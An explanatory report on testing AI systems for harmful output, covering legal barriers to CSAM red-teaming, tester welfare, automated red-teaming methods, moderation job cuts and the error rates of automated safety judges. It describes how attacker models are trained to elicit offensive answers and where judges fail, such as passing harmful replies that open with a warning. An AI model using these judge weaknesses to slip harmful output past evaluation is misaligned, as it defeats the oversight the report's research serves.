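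It is also unclear how the system will protect testers' mental health. In 2025, the government promised to set up a group of experts to help design safeguards and "support the wellbeing of researchers involved". Hanson promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" in the House of Lords, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Yet the testing provisions don't mention welfare, and the memorandum says only that the conditions are likely to be technical. The minister could still require counseling or limits on viewing time. But if those rules appear only in individual authorizations, Parliament won't vote on them and the public may never see them.

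### What indirect tests leave unknown

For now, developers rely largely on tests that avoid asking for illegal images. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) recommends lawful proxies, meaning content or situations close enough to the illegal ones to expose a model's weaknesses. The coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, acknowledges that using proxies limits what testing can reveal.

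Thorn suggests treating a model that can depict both children and adult nudity as capable of combining them. Testers can check each ability separately without requesting anything illegal. This is a sensible way to decide which models need safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards work. Two models with both abilities could differ greatly in how many prohibited requests they block.

Weakness in one of the two abilities doesn't prove that a model is safe either. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described preliminary research to Mithani in which her team automatically removed about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children. The model could still produce a child wearing glasses, a new but harmless combination. Removing training images may reduce the risk, but developers can't assume that doing so eliminates it.

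Developers can also measure how often a system refuses prohibited requests written as text. If they switch off the image generator, they can test whether the filter in front of it recognizes these requests, with no risk of creating an image. They won't learn what the generator would have produced from the requests that got through, or whether a later check would have caught the result. A 99% refusal rate on blunt requests is also weak evidence of how the system would handle a determined offender. And a filter could score 100% by refusing every question about child abuse, including one from a survivor looking for help.

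Even text can be legally risky to test. The offenses listed in the UK Act include possessing a manual on abusing children, and Hanson wrote that the government had widened the testing power partly to cover advice on grooming. A chatbot that failed such a test might give the tester an illegal document.

Software that scans a model's output for likely CSAM reduces how much people have to see. But by the time the software blocks an illegal image, the model has already created it. Developers also need real examples to find out how many images the software misses, and few organizations are allowed to hold them. Thorn's engineers have to send their detection models to authorized partners and wait for feedback, which slows their work. People still have to look at some of the material, since OpenAI recommends human review before a company reports a suspected case.

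Even lawful tests sometimes produce illegal images by accident. Companies must report these to the relevant authority, which in the United States is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The Tech Coalition has created a standard form for marking these reports as the result of testing, so that investigators don't waste time looking for a typical suspect or victim.

A company that tests more thoroughly will probably have more failures to report. The coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is very different from 500 in 10 million. The failure rate is 50% in the first case and 0.005% in the second. If journalists and regulators look only at the total, a company may prefer not to search hard. Concern for its reputation could therefore limit testing even if the legal risk disappeared.

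### If the legal barrier falls

The amount of direct testing depends on the strictest of several limits, including what the law allows, what the company will pay for, and what its testers can bear. The law currently allows so little that testers' psychological limits rarely affect how much testing is done. Those limits would matter more often if the law exempted such testing.

Suppose a company gets legal permission to test its model, and each new version requires 100 hours of checking images. Four authorized testers, each limited to one hour a day on this material, would finish in 25 working days. If two quit because of distress, the other two would need 50. If the company released a new version every six weeks (about 30 working days), it could no longer test each one fully, even though the law allowed it.

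Nobody knows how likely this testing is to harm the people who do it, because no authorized testing program has published data on its staff. Moderators of CSAM describe intrusive mental images, which is reason to expect that some testers would suffer too. Testers might see fewer images than moderators do, but they would also have to write the requests. Knowing that an image is synthetic may help, though perhaps less if it shows a recognizable child.

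The legal controls could also make it harder to protect testers. Rotating people off the work requires a larger team, but every additional person with access increases the risk of a leak or of an offender joining the team. If one of four authorized testers declines the worst images, the company can pass them only to the other three unless it gets further authorization. It would also need authorization to ask an outside specialist to settle a disagreement.

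Companies might respond to an exemption by hiring vendors, especially if it covered contractors, as Pfefferkorn's proposal would. Pixel Envy notes that AI companies often outsource red-teaming to workers in developing countries. But an American or British exemption wouldn't protect a worker in a country where creating the images remained a crime. A company could then move the psychological risk to workers abroad, who would also face a legal risk that its own staff no longer faced.

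The UK could find out fairly easily when the psychological strain on testers starts to restrict testing. Its regulations could require each authorized organization to report how many hours its testers spent viewing images, how many images they declined to view, how many testers left, and which planned tests went unfinished.

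## Does automated testing spare people, or move the exposure elsewhere?

Automated testing spares people a lot of writing and reading, but it can leave a few of them with a higher proportion of harmful material in what they still review. Developers seem to have adopted it mainly to save money and run larger tests. People still label examples for the software, check its decisions and examine whatever it can't handle. Nobody appears to have measured whether those people are better or worse off than before.

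### How machines took over the writing and scoring

In its early study, Anthropic paid crowdworkers to write almost 39,000 attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a language model could write them instead. The model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. The model produced 500,000 questions from little more than the heading "List of questions to ask someone", and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%).

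The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, then trained the question-writing model by rewarding it when its questions drew offensive answers. One version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Because it relied so heavily on one kind of question, its high attack success rate came with poor coverage. Another version, which the researchers penalized more heavily for straying from its original behavior, wrote questions about as difficult and varied as those of paid human attackers.

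*AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that Google researchers developed to get broader coverage by planning it in advance. A developer has a language model list harmful subjects, types of text and places, then combine them into prompts. One prompt asked for a guide to using loopholes in Chilean tax law to avoid paying tax on gambling winnings. About 41% of the prompts named a place from the researchers' list, compared with less than 3% in four older datasets. The comparison favors AART because the researchers had told their model to mention places and the makers of the older datasets had not. It shows that the method produces prompts that follow the developer's plan, but not that it finds more failures.

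AI models also began to replace people in judging harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's models to be harmless by having an AI model compare replies against written principles, without new human labels for harmfulness. An automated judge in a harm evaluation does much the same job, though this one was used for training rather than testing.

Both kinds of automation are now routine at the largest developers. As described earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI have their own models play malicious users or write attacks, and OpenAI has also used language models as graders. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) reports that Microsoft found, after red-teaming 100 products, that automation widens coverage but human oversight remains essential.

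### Did developers automate to protect workers?

Zhang and colleagues list cost, worker protection and scale as arguments for automated red-teaming, citing Perez's team for the first and Radharapu's for the second. These arguments carry very different weights in the original papers and in recent interviews with people who build red-teaming datasets.

| Source | Main reasons for automating | Place of worker protection |
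|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues (2022) | Human annotation is expensive, which limits the number and variety of tests | Not among the reasons |
| Bai and colleagues (2022) | Human supervision becomes more efficient, transparent and targeted | A benefit mentioned near the end |
| Radharapu and colleagues (2023) | Manual tests are hard to repeat or adapt, and not varied enough | An additional reason |
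| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), interviews | There are too many replies to read, and human evaluators are hard to recruit | Not among the reasons |

Srivastava and colleagues also justify automation by cost, speed, scale and consistency. But their review is mostly about cybersecurity, where testers spend less time on disturbing material, so it provides little evidence about why people automate tests for abuse or self-harm.

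Stated reasons are imperfect evidence of motive. Researchers write for technical readers, who may care more about coverage than working conditions. A company that stresses how badly the work hurts people may help them sue it. But a company cutting jobs has an incentive to present the cuts as a kindness.

What developers automated first may be a better guide to their motives. A developer who mainly wanted to protect workers would presumably start with the most upsetting material. Radharapu's team demonstrated their method on dangerous and illegal activities. Some example prompts are about kidnapping and bombs, but others are about graffiti, insurance fraud and illegal logging, which most people could write about without much distress.

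Scale alone would also have been enough reason to automate the judging. One competition produced more than 2 million chats, and its organizer would have needed an automated judge even if every chat had been harmless.

One interviewee said that evaluators were hard to recruit and that it was impossible to involve people at every step, but didn't explain in the published quotation why recruitment was hard. A small budget is a likely reason, though people may also turn the work down because it is unpleasant. If so, distress encouraged automation without anyone intending to protect workers.

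Worker protection was probably a sincere but secondary reason for automating testing. Developers would have automated without it to cut costs and test at a larger scale, and neither goal requires them to check whether the remaining workers are any better off.

### What people still have to read

An automated judge can reduce how much harmful text people read later, but it has to learn what counts as harmful, often from examples that people have already read and labeled. Perez and colleagues used a classifier trained on an existing dataset of conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots. To produce whole conversations, their attacking model also imitated 85 of the worst conversations in that dataset, each with at least seven offensive replies. Bai and colleagues scored harmfulness with a model trained on crowdworkers' ratings. The Kenyan workers who labeled graphic text for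 OpenAI did so to train a detector.

If people label 10,000 replies once and an automated judge then scores a million, there is very little human exposure per test, which can make the labeling worthwhile. But labels go out of date when the developer changes its definition of harm. Anthropic originally asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two replies, which probably favored canned refusals. It later told them to prefer the more thoughtful reply if both were similarly harmless. One of its scoring models had learned from the older choices, and Bai and colleagues suspect that it kept rewarding evasive replies. Correcting such a model may require people to label new examples.

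A developer can avoid some of this labeling by giving a language model written instructions for judging replies, but someone has to know what those instructions should say. One of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees read through a model's outputs to look for patterns before writing the instructions. Another hired workers on Mechanical Turk afterward to check whether a classifier's ratings of offensiveness were good enough to trust. A third used a machine first, then a set of rules, and finally "human eyes".

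People also settle cases that the software gets wrong or can't classify, some of which need a specialist, such as a chemist. When a classifier raises many false alarms, Perez and colleagues advise developers to treat its results as candidates for other classifiers or people to confirm.

New kinds of harm are the hardest to test for automatically. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), which presents a method for red-teaming without a ready-made classifier, notes that developers often can't anticipate or define a model's harmful behavior in advance. A classifier for hate speech won't detect misinformation, so somebody has to read unfamiliar outputs before anyone can build a classifier for a new harm. Warnings are also less useful to these readers, because nobody knows yet what they will find.

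### Less reading, but more harm per hour

Automation can reduce the total amount of harmful material people see while increasing the amount each remaining worker sees. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 replies, 200 of them harmful, and 20 people divide the reading equally. The developer then introduces an automated judge that flags 500 replies, including 180 of the harmful ones, and keeps one person to check all the flagged replies. The total number of harmful replies people see falls from 200 to 180, but the number the remaining worker sees rises from an average of 10 to 180.

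| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replies people read | 10,000 | 500 |
| Harmful replies people see | 200 | 180 |
| People | 20 | 1 |
| Replies each person reads | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful replies each person sees | 10 | 180 |

The team reads 95% less, and 19 of its 20 members no longer see any of the material. The remaining person reads as much as before but sees 18 times as many harmful replies. At a minute per reply, that person now sees a harmful one about every three minutes instead of about every 50.

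The effect depends on which replies the judge sends to people. In the example, it sends them everything it flags as possibly harmful. A developer could instead have it classify all the clear cases and send people only the doubtful ones. Their work would be harder but not necessarily more upsetting, since a doubtful reply may be a vague remark about dieting. The most severe replies are often among the easiest to recognize, so this could spare people many of them. Someone would still need to check a sample of the clear cases, because the judge can misclassify replies that seem clear.

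Automation also makes it easy to produce more harmful material, so people can see more harmful replies than before even when a machine does 99% of the checking. In the earlier example of a small self-harm evaluation, people read 2,000 outputs, about 40 of them harmful. If someone checked only 1% of the 18,444 answers that Perez's classifier flagged, they would read 184, and most of those would be offensive if the classifier was reasonably accurate.

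The hours people spend reading are a misleading measure of whether automation has protected anyone. A developer would also need to count the harmful items each person sees and record how severe they are.

### What happened to content moderators

Social media companies automated moderation earlier. In 2021, TikTok announced that software in the United States and Canada would remove videos in categories such as nudity, violence and graphic content without a moderator watching them first. Kastrenakes reported in The Verge that one of TikTok's stated reasons was to limit the "volume of distressing videos" that moderators had to watch. This is better evidence of a protective motive than anything in the early papers on automated red-teaming, because TikTok started with some of the most upsetting categories. But TikTok also wanted to speed up moderation, and it chose areas where its software could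 do the job about as well as people.

TikTok has also reported that automation made 91% of its removals of rule-breaking content, according to Social TV's *TikTok strengthens platform safety efforts*. The company said this lets its safety teams concentrate on complex areas such as appeals and fast-moving events. The 91% is a share of removals, so it doesn't show how much disturbing material moderators still watch. The complex work can also expose them to such material, because an appeal can bring a graphic video back for review and a fast-moving event may be a massacre.

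#### Training a replacement

Each moderation decision pairs a post with a verdict, so a classifier can learn from it. In July 2025, TikTok workers in Berlin went on strike over plans to close their department. heise online's *Berlin* reported that German moderators had trained the AI that was taking their jobs, and the European Federation of Journalists' *Germany* reported that the strikers' slogan began "We trained your machines". About 150 jobs were at risk, though some were in outreach to video creators (Desmarais, 2025).

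Some moderators may not have known that their decisions would train a classifier, in which case they couldn't have asked for a share of what it saves. El Salto's *Moderadores de Facebook y TikTok* (2026) describes people in Barcelona who thought they would be tracking fake news but spent years viewing the worst of social media, and its headline claims that their mental health was sacrificed to train AI. The Swiss site infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) adds that nobody told the moderators why they were doing the work.

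However, AI may not have caused the job losses at Telus in Barcelona, which Telus and Meta attribute to the end of their contract. In November 2026, the Catalan court paused its ruling on the dismissals while it sought a contract involving Meta's subcontractor, according to Barna News' *Court seeks Meta contract after Barcelona job cuts* (2026).

#### Where the work went

TikTok's cuts moved some of the exposure to other workers. It said it would give the Berlin team's work to AI and contract workers, according to Wahmkow and Kerr's *Germany* (2025). The union ver.di said in a statement that conditions at the outside companies were significantly worse (The Left Berlin, *TikTok refuses to take responsibility*, 2025). The union was fighting the cuts, so it had a reason to stress this, but evidence from Colombia suggests that wages, at least, can be far lower. Some moderators at the outsourcing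 company Teleperformance earned as little as £235 a month there in 2022, compared with about £2,000 for UK moderators, according to TBIJ's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024). TikTok justified its British job cuts by promising greater accuracy, consistency and scalability.

The cuts have since reached specialists. In July 2026, TikTok announced plans to eliminate 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its staff there, mostly in trust and safety. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that, according to the union Data-CWU, the people at risk included specialists in child abuse material, violent extremism and self-harm, as well as people who write the rules. It also reports that the platforms are moving some work to cheaper countries. An AI developer that made similar cuts would lose the people best able to recognize a new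 form of abuse or notice that its automated judge was missing one.

#### Did the remaining work get harder?

Zhang and colleagues think early automation may have led companies to treat moderators more harshly. Companies expected moderators to keep up with a faster system without giving them more support, and moderators responded by quitting and suing. Software can also add to the workload by wrongly flagging harmless posts, such as those about LGBTQ+ issues, which moderators then have to review. Zhang's team suggests this could lead to burnout.

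These effects are plausible, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure them. Moderators also quit and sued because of the content itself, low pay and poor care. The amount of content on social media was growing quickly, so without automation their workload might have been even heavier. False alarms probably do less psychological harm per item than graphic videos, though they waste time and may make a quota harder to meet.

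A proper comparison would follow moderators before and after their employer introduced a new system, recording what they watched, how fast they had to work and how they felt. The surveys described earlier don't do this, so we can't tell whether automation has made the average remaining moderator healthier or sicker. The moderation precedent does show clearly that companies may use automation to cut staff and move work to contractors.

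### Should people do this work at all?

The humane argument for full automation starts with how much material people would otherwise have to read. If workers spent a minute on each chat and were limited to two hours a day, reading the competition's 2 million chats would take almost 17,000 person-days, or a year's work for about 67 people. No developer is likely to pay for that, and it would be hard to justify exposing so many people to the material if a machine could do most of the reading. Testing less would protect workers, but users would encounter the failures the tests missed.

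Automation could also relieve members of marginalized groups. Radharapu and colleagues point out that manual red-teaming relies on them because their experience makes them especially useful. If a machine could learn to recognize an insult from a few hundred of their labels, making them read thousands more would be cruel. Bai and colleagues similarly hoped that developers would no longer need "an army of human red teamers" to do "rather unsavory work".

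Yet Bai and colleagues also warned that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people haven't thoroughly tested and observed. Failures that nobody foresaw could then reach the public.

Zhang and colleagues object to full automation for three reasons, the first of which concerns skill. They argue that developers treat human time as something to minimize, when automation could help red-teamers get better at their work. People probably learn to judge hard cases partly by seeing many ordinary ones, so a new red-teamer who sees only the cases software can't handle may never get that practice. Zhang and colleagues suggest training newcomers on material that gradually becomes more severe, and using software to produce variations on prompts that experts wrote.

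Their second concern is agency, meaning red-teamers' power to make meaningful decisions about their work. They believe that seeing moderators mainly as victims encouraged companies to replace them instead of improving their conditions or making better use of their expertise. A red-teamer who can choose what to pursue may follow up an odd reply that no one had planned to test. Perez's results give this some support. The model that kept generating questions about invisibility was succeeding by its own measure, and someone had to notice that the questions were nearly all the same.

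The third is sensitivity to context. Zhang and colleagues cite moderation software that removed pictures of women breastfeeding and Facebook's failure to detect hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. Some harms depend on local customs or politics, and a standard test may miss them. But people who don't know the place or the language miss them too, so these examples don't show that an average annotator would have done better.

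Zhang and colleagues present an argument rather than an experiment, and they rely heavily on the comparison with moderation. Red-teaming may differ, because a red-teamer can have a machine write many versions of a good idea, while a moderator usually can't choose what to review next. Automation could therefore give some red-teamers more control over their work.

There is better evidence that people and automated methods find different problems. In Perez's comparison, 36% of the human attackers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% to 19% of the machine-generated ones, depending on the method. The automated methods were therefore better at finding innocent-looking questions that led to offensive answers, while people tested more of the responses to openly abusive users. A developer that used only one approach would probably miss some failures.

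Zhang's team and Radharapu's both favor combining automated and human testing, with machines finding common problems and people focusing on what machines handle badly. This is probably the best arrangement for finding harm, but it can concentrate people's exposure, as in the example above. Zhang's team suggests reducing the exposure with tools such as artistic filters for realistic images, which would help less with text.

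Keeping more people would help with both. If the developer in the example had kept all 20 readers and divided the 500 flagged replies among them, each would have spent 25 minutes reading and seen nine harmful replies, one fewer than before. The developer would have saved just as many hours of reading and still had 20 people who knew what its chatbot's failures looked like. But it would have had to find them other work for the rest of the day or pay them for less work.

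## How accurate are automated judges on the content people are spared?

Automated judges label some kinds of hate speech about as well as paid crowdworkers do. They are less reliable on harmful answers that open with a warning, on implied harm, and in several languages. Their error rates on the most disturbing material are often unknown, because measuring them would require people to read a lot of that material.

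### How a judge's mistakes change the score

A judge can miss harmful output or wrongly flag harmless output. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs it passes. In the last example, the judge flagged 180 of the 200 harmful replies, so its sensitivity was 90%. It passed 9,480 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so its specificity was about 97%.

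The harm rate that a judge reports adds the harmful outputs it catches to the harmless ones it wrongly flags:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's replies are harmful on each of two subjects, weapons and self-harm. The judge's specificity is 95% on both, but its sensitivity is 80% on weapons and 40% on self-harm, where the danger is often implied. The table shows the results for 10,000 replies on each subject.

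| | Weapons | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful replies flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Harmless replies wrongly flagged | 475 | 475 |
| Reported harm rate | 8.75% | 6.75% |
| Replies judged correctly | 94.25% | 92.25% |

The chatbot is equally harmful on both subjects but looks safer on self-harm, so a developer with limited time might work on weapons first. The judge's overall accuracy is a poor way to detect the problem, because it falls by only two points when sensitivity halves. Even a judge that marked every reply safe would be 95% accurate.

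Both reported rates are too high, because harmless replies are so common that false alarms outnumber missed harm. A chatbot that never failed would still get a 5% harm rate from this judge, fifty times what AILuminate allows for its top grade. For a very unsafe model, the judge understates harm. On weapons, it does so when the true rate is above 20%, and overstates harm below that. An imperfect judge therefore makes the gap between safe and unsafe models look smaller than it is.

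Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula from 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For weapons, this gives 0.0375 ÷ 0.75, or 5%. For self-harm, it gives 0.0175 ÷ 0.35, which is also 5%.

The correction works only if the developer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the material in question. Someone who applied the weapons figures to self-harm would get 2.3%, less than half the true rate. The formula's denominator also measures how good the judge is. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless replies at the same rate. When it is close to 0, a small error in any of the other figures changes the result greatly.

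### Where judges match crowdworkers

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model labels for hostility toward immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. Six crowdworkers labeled 5,000 comments. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, labeled almost 26,000, including the same 5,000. The researchers trained small classifiers on each set of labels, then tested them on comments that several crowdworkers had voted on.

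Classifiers trained on 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels did about as well as those trained on 3,800 human labels. Three of the four classifiers did better with nearly 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels than with the 3,800 human ones. One classifier's score rose from 0.726 to 0.771, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.2's labels cost $28 and the human labels cost $316. The classifiers were scored against the human vote, which if anything favored those trained on human labels.

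Hakimi and colleagues call reducing human annotation of harmful content "an explicit motivation for this work", though they mainly measured cost. They cite earlier research in which ChatGPT matched trained annotators' labels more often than crowdworkers did, at about a thirtieth of the price. A model can label most short public comments like these, so there seems little reason to make people read tens of thousands of them.

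Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels made about two false alarms for every miss, the same balance as those trained on human labels. But every version of both models labeled far more comments about border control hostile than the crowdworkers did, with gaps of 45 to 63 percentage points. Words that people use to discuss borders apparently triggered the label whichever side the writer took. There were too few such comments for this bias to noticeably affect the overall score, but it is serious because a platform that relied on these labels could remove a lot of legitimate criticism of immigration policy.

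Better instructions removed some other biases. The crowdworkers had been asked whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, separately, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. When GPT-5.2 was given both questions as one, it called 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition hostile. When it was asked them separately, it called 34% hostile, almost exactly the human rate. So a judge can look biased partly because its developer combined two questions into one.

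### Why agreement is not accuracy

Language models often agree with each other more than people do, which can make their labels look more trustworthy than they are. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) used six models to label nearly 100,000 posts on X about the 2024 US election. Then 34 crowdworkers checked 1,000 of the posts, with three people labeling each one.

In the table below, kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The last column treats the crowdworkers' majority vote as correct and shows how much of it a vote among three models caught.

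| Category | Kappa among models | Kappa among people | Posts the models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.75 | 0.43 | 81% |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 0.32 | 64% |
| Sensationalism | 0.60 | 0.23 | 62% |
| Speculation | 0.58 | 0.21 | 85% |
| Satire | 0.53 | 0.16 | 49% |

In every category, the models agreed with each other much more than the crowdworkers did. But the models missed about a third of the posts that most crowdworkers called hate speech.

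A majority vote won't correct a mistake that automated judges share, just as it won't correct one that annotators make by all taking the same shortcut. Models trained on similar text may well rely on the same cues.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four specialized safety judges shared mistakes. It tested them against 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models under attack. On some types of request, the judges were almost unanimous but wrong. One judge was right only 17% of the time on replies that the other three all misjudged. If the judges' mistakes had been unrelated, this figure would have been close to its usual accuracy, which for these judges was a little over 50%.

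That accuracy is hardly better than guessing, but the study probably makes judges look worse than they are on ordinary output. To save money, the researchers asked people to label only replies that another automated judge had already flagged. 78% of those turned out to be harmless, so the sample was full of harmless replies that a machine could easily mistake for harmful ones. The sample also left out every reply the first judge hadn't flagged, so it can't show how much harm that judge missed.

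The human labels in the election study are uncertain too. The crowdworkers often disagreed about hate speech (kappa = 0.32), and those further to the political right were somewhat more likely to apply the label. Some of the models' apparent misses may be posts the crowdworkers mislabelled. The study is therefore stronger evidence that agreement can't replace checking against human judgement than it is of the models' exact sensitivity.

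### Differences between harms

One test suggests that automated judges are more reliable on disturbing material than on professional advice, even though people have labeled less of the disturbing material. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same replies in six languages. Most judges were more consistent about replies to requests involving violence, self-harm or crime than about advice in regulated fields such as finance. On a measure similar to kappa, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.80 for its safety verdicts on the first group and 0.46 on the second. This is probably because a violent request is usually obvious, while bad financial advice can look reasonable.

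The researchers had no human labels to compare with, so a judge could have been consistently wrong. They also show that a high percentage of matching verdicts can mean very little. On advice, one judge gave the same safety verdict across languages 98.7% of the time, but its agreement score was only 0.09 after adjusting for chance, because it gave nearly every reply the same verdict.

Automated judges seem to detect implied harm less reliably than explicit harm. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, first tested four models on datasets that combine many harms into a single label. On one collection of chatbot conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 99% of the unsafe text. When they asked only whether the writer had a harmful intention, it caught 16%. GPT-5.2 caught 73% on that narrower question, so the weakness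 isn't universal. But a judge can evidently score well on a combined label by reacting to offensive words and still miss polite text with a dangerous purpose.

Judges can also overestimate harm, particularly in messages about mental health. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026), 321 people rated distress in 1,198 Reddit posts from six communities, including veterans, mothers and nonbinary people. On posts where the community saw little or no distress, open models matched the community's rating only 31% to 44% of the time, mostly because they rated the distress too high. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also overestimated distress on these posts, while Claude Opus 4 was more cautious. Human outsiders who didn't know which community a post came from erred about equally in both directions, so an outsider's perspective alone doesn't explain the models' overestimates.

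These posts came from people, but a judge with a similar bias could skew a self-harm evaluation of chatbots. If it mistakes ordinary sadness for a crisis, it might fail a chatbot for answering calmly and reward one that sends every unhappy user to a helpline.

*AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 versions of language models as judges of conversations between people and AI companions. They wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 26%, so a companion that never did anything wrong would appear to fail about a quarter of the time. The 3% rate doesn't prove that the model was a good judge, since one that flagged nothing would score 0%. These rates are averages over conversations, so we can't tell from them whether judges get worse as a conversation gets longer.

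### Differences between languages

Public AI institutes from several countries tested two open models' safeguards in ten languages, and compared an automated judge's labels with people's to see how far they could trust the judge. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge and people disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili.

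A lack of training data can't fully explain this ranking, because there is far more text in Japanese than in Kiswahili. Most languages had only a few annotators, so some of the differences may come from how strict those annotators were. Some replies were also gibberish, which is hard for both people and machines to label as safe or unsafe.

The most common reason for disagreement was a reply that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these replies. Hurried annotators could also rate a reply based on its opening alone, as in the earlier example of replies that open with a refusal. A judge trained on their labels might learn to do the same.

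Another small test found automated judges less accurate in Swahili. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two safety judges with human labels on 50 harmful prompts per language. The better judge was right every time in Korean, 86% of the time in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% of the time in Swahili. With only 50 prompts, the true accuracy in Swahili could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. The annotators also read every reply in a Korean translation by GPT-5, so translation errors could have removed harmful content or added some that wasn't in the original.

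Many multilingual tests check only a small share of the judge's verdicts. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers 12 South Asian languages and uses GPT-4o as the judge, reports that people checked 5% of the verdicts, with a kappa of about 0.64 across languages and kinds of harm. That is respectable overall, but an average could hide one language in which the judge is nearly useless. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and had to create a separate category for those that give a single figure without saying which languages it includes.

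All these tests use text, so their error rates don't necessarily apply to images, audio or video, which may include much of the material that people most need to be spared. Most of the judges tested are older than the best current models, which may do better.

### How the choice of judge changes the result

Rewording an automated judge's instructions can substantially change a safety score. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge six models' replies to 400 harmful requests. The measured harm rate for one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rephrasing an instruction without changing its structure or the role it gave the judge moved the rate by as much as 20.1 percentage points.

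The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under every version, but those in the middle often swapped. GLM-5 failed more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one version (7.9% vs. 5.8%) but less often under another (15.0% vs. 16.8%). Without human labels, there's no way to tell which version was right.

The effect also depended on the subject. Rates for copyright changed by up to 39.6 points, while those for harassment didn't change at all. No version found any harassment in the replies, but a judge that could never recognize harassment would have produced the same result, so the unchanged rate doesn't show that automated judges are reliable on harassment.

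Two judges can flag similar shares of replies while detecting different harms. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that look up documents before they answer, three judges flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of replies. Each was more sensitive to different categories of harm, so a developer could make a particular harm look rarer by choosing another judge, without changing the total much.

False alarms can mislead researchers about attacks as well as models. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms. That attack generates many replies, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless one.

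In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often machine labels lead to a false conclusion. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labeling tasks from social science, including some on hate speech. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether British Conservative manifestos are more right-wing on economics than Labour ones. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. Careful wording of the instructions made little difference on average. Errors were most common when the result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, as it often is when a developer tests whether an update made its model slightly safer.

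### What it costs people to check a judge

Someone has to read harmful material to find out how much of it a judge catches. Suppose people have confirmed that 100 replies are harmful, and the judge flags 80 of them. The judge's measured sensitivity is 80%, with a standard error (the typical size of an error due to chance) of 4 percentage points, since √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04. The true figure could plausibly be from about 72% to 88%.

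A developer that wanted this precision for 14 categories of harm in 10 languages would need 14,000 confirmed harmful replies. If three people read each reply, there would be 42,000 readings. At a minute each, these would take 700 hours, or 350 person-days under a two-hour daily limit. If the same three people did all the reading in their language, each would read 1,400 harmful replies, compared with about 40 for an annotator in the earlier self-harm evaluation.

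The developer also has to find the harmful replies. At a harm rate of 5%, people would have to read 280,000 randomly chosen replies to find 14,000 harmful ones. The judge could pick out likely candidates, but this would leave out the harmful replies it fails to flag. Red-teamers or another model could write harmful examples, though these might be easier to recognize than real failures. Someone would also still have to confirm that they are harmful.

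#### Checking what the judge passed

Checking equal numbers of flagged and passed replies can make a judge look more accurate than it is. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), people checked 100 replies that a judge had flagged and 100 that it had passed. The judge agreed with them 93% of the time. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it had passed a harmful reply, and the paper concludes that its harm rates are "mild under-estimates".

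How much the judge undercounts harm depends on how many replies it passes. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 replies and makes errors at the same rates as in that sample. Then 99 of the flagged replies are harmful, and so are 117 (13%) of the 900 it passed. The true harm rate is 21.6%, more than twice the reported 10%, and the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful replies it flags, is only 46%.

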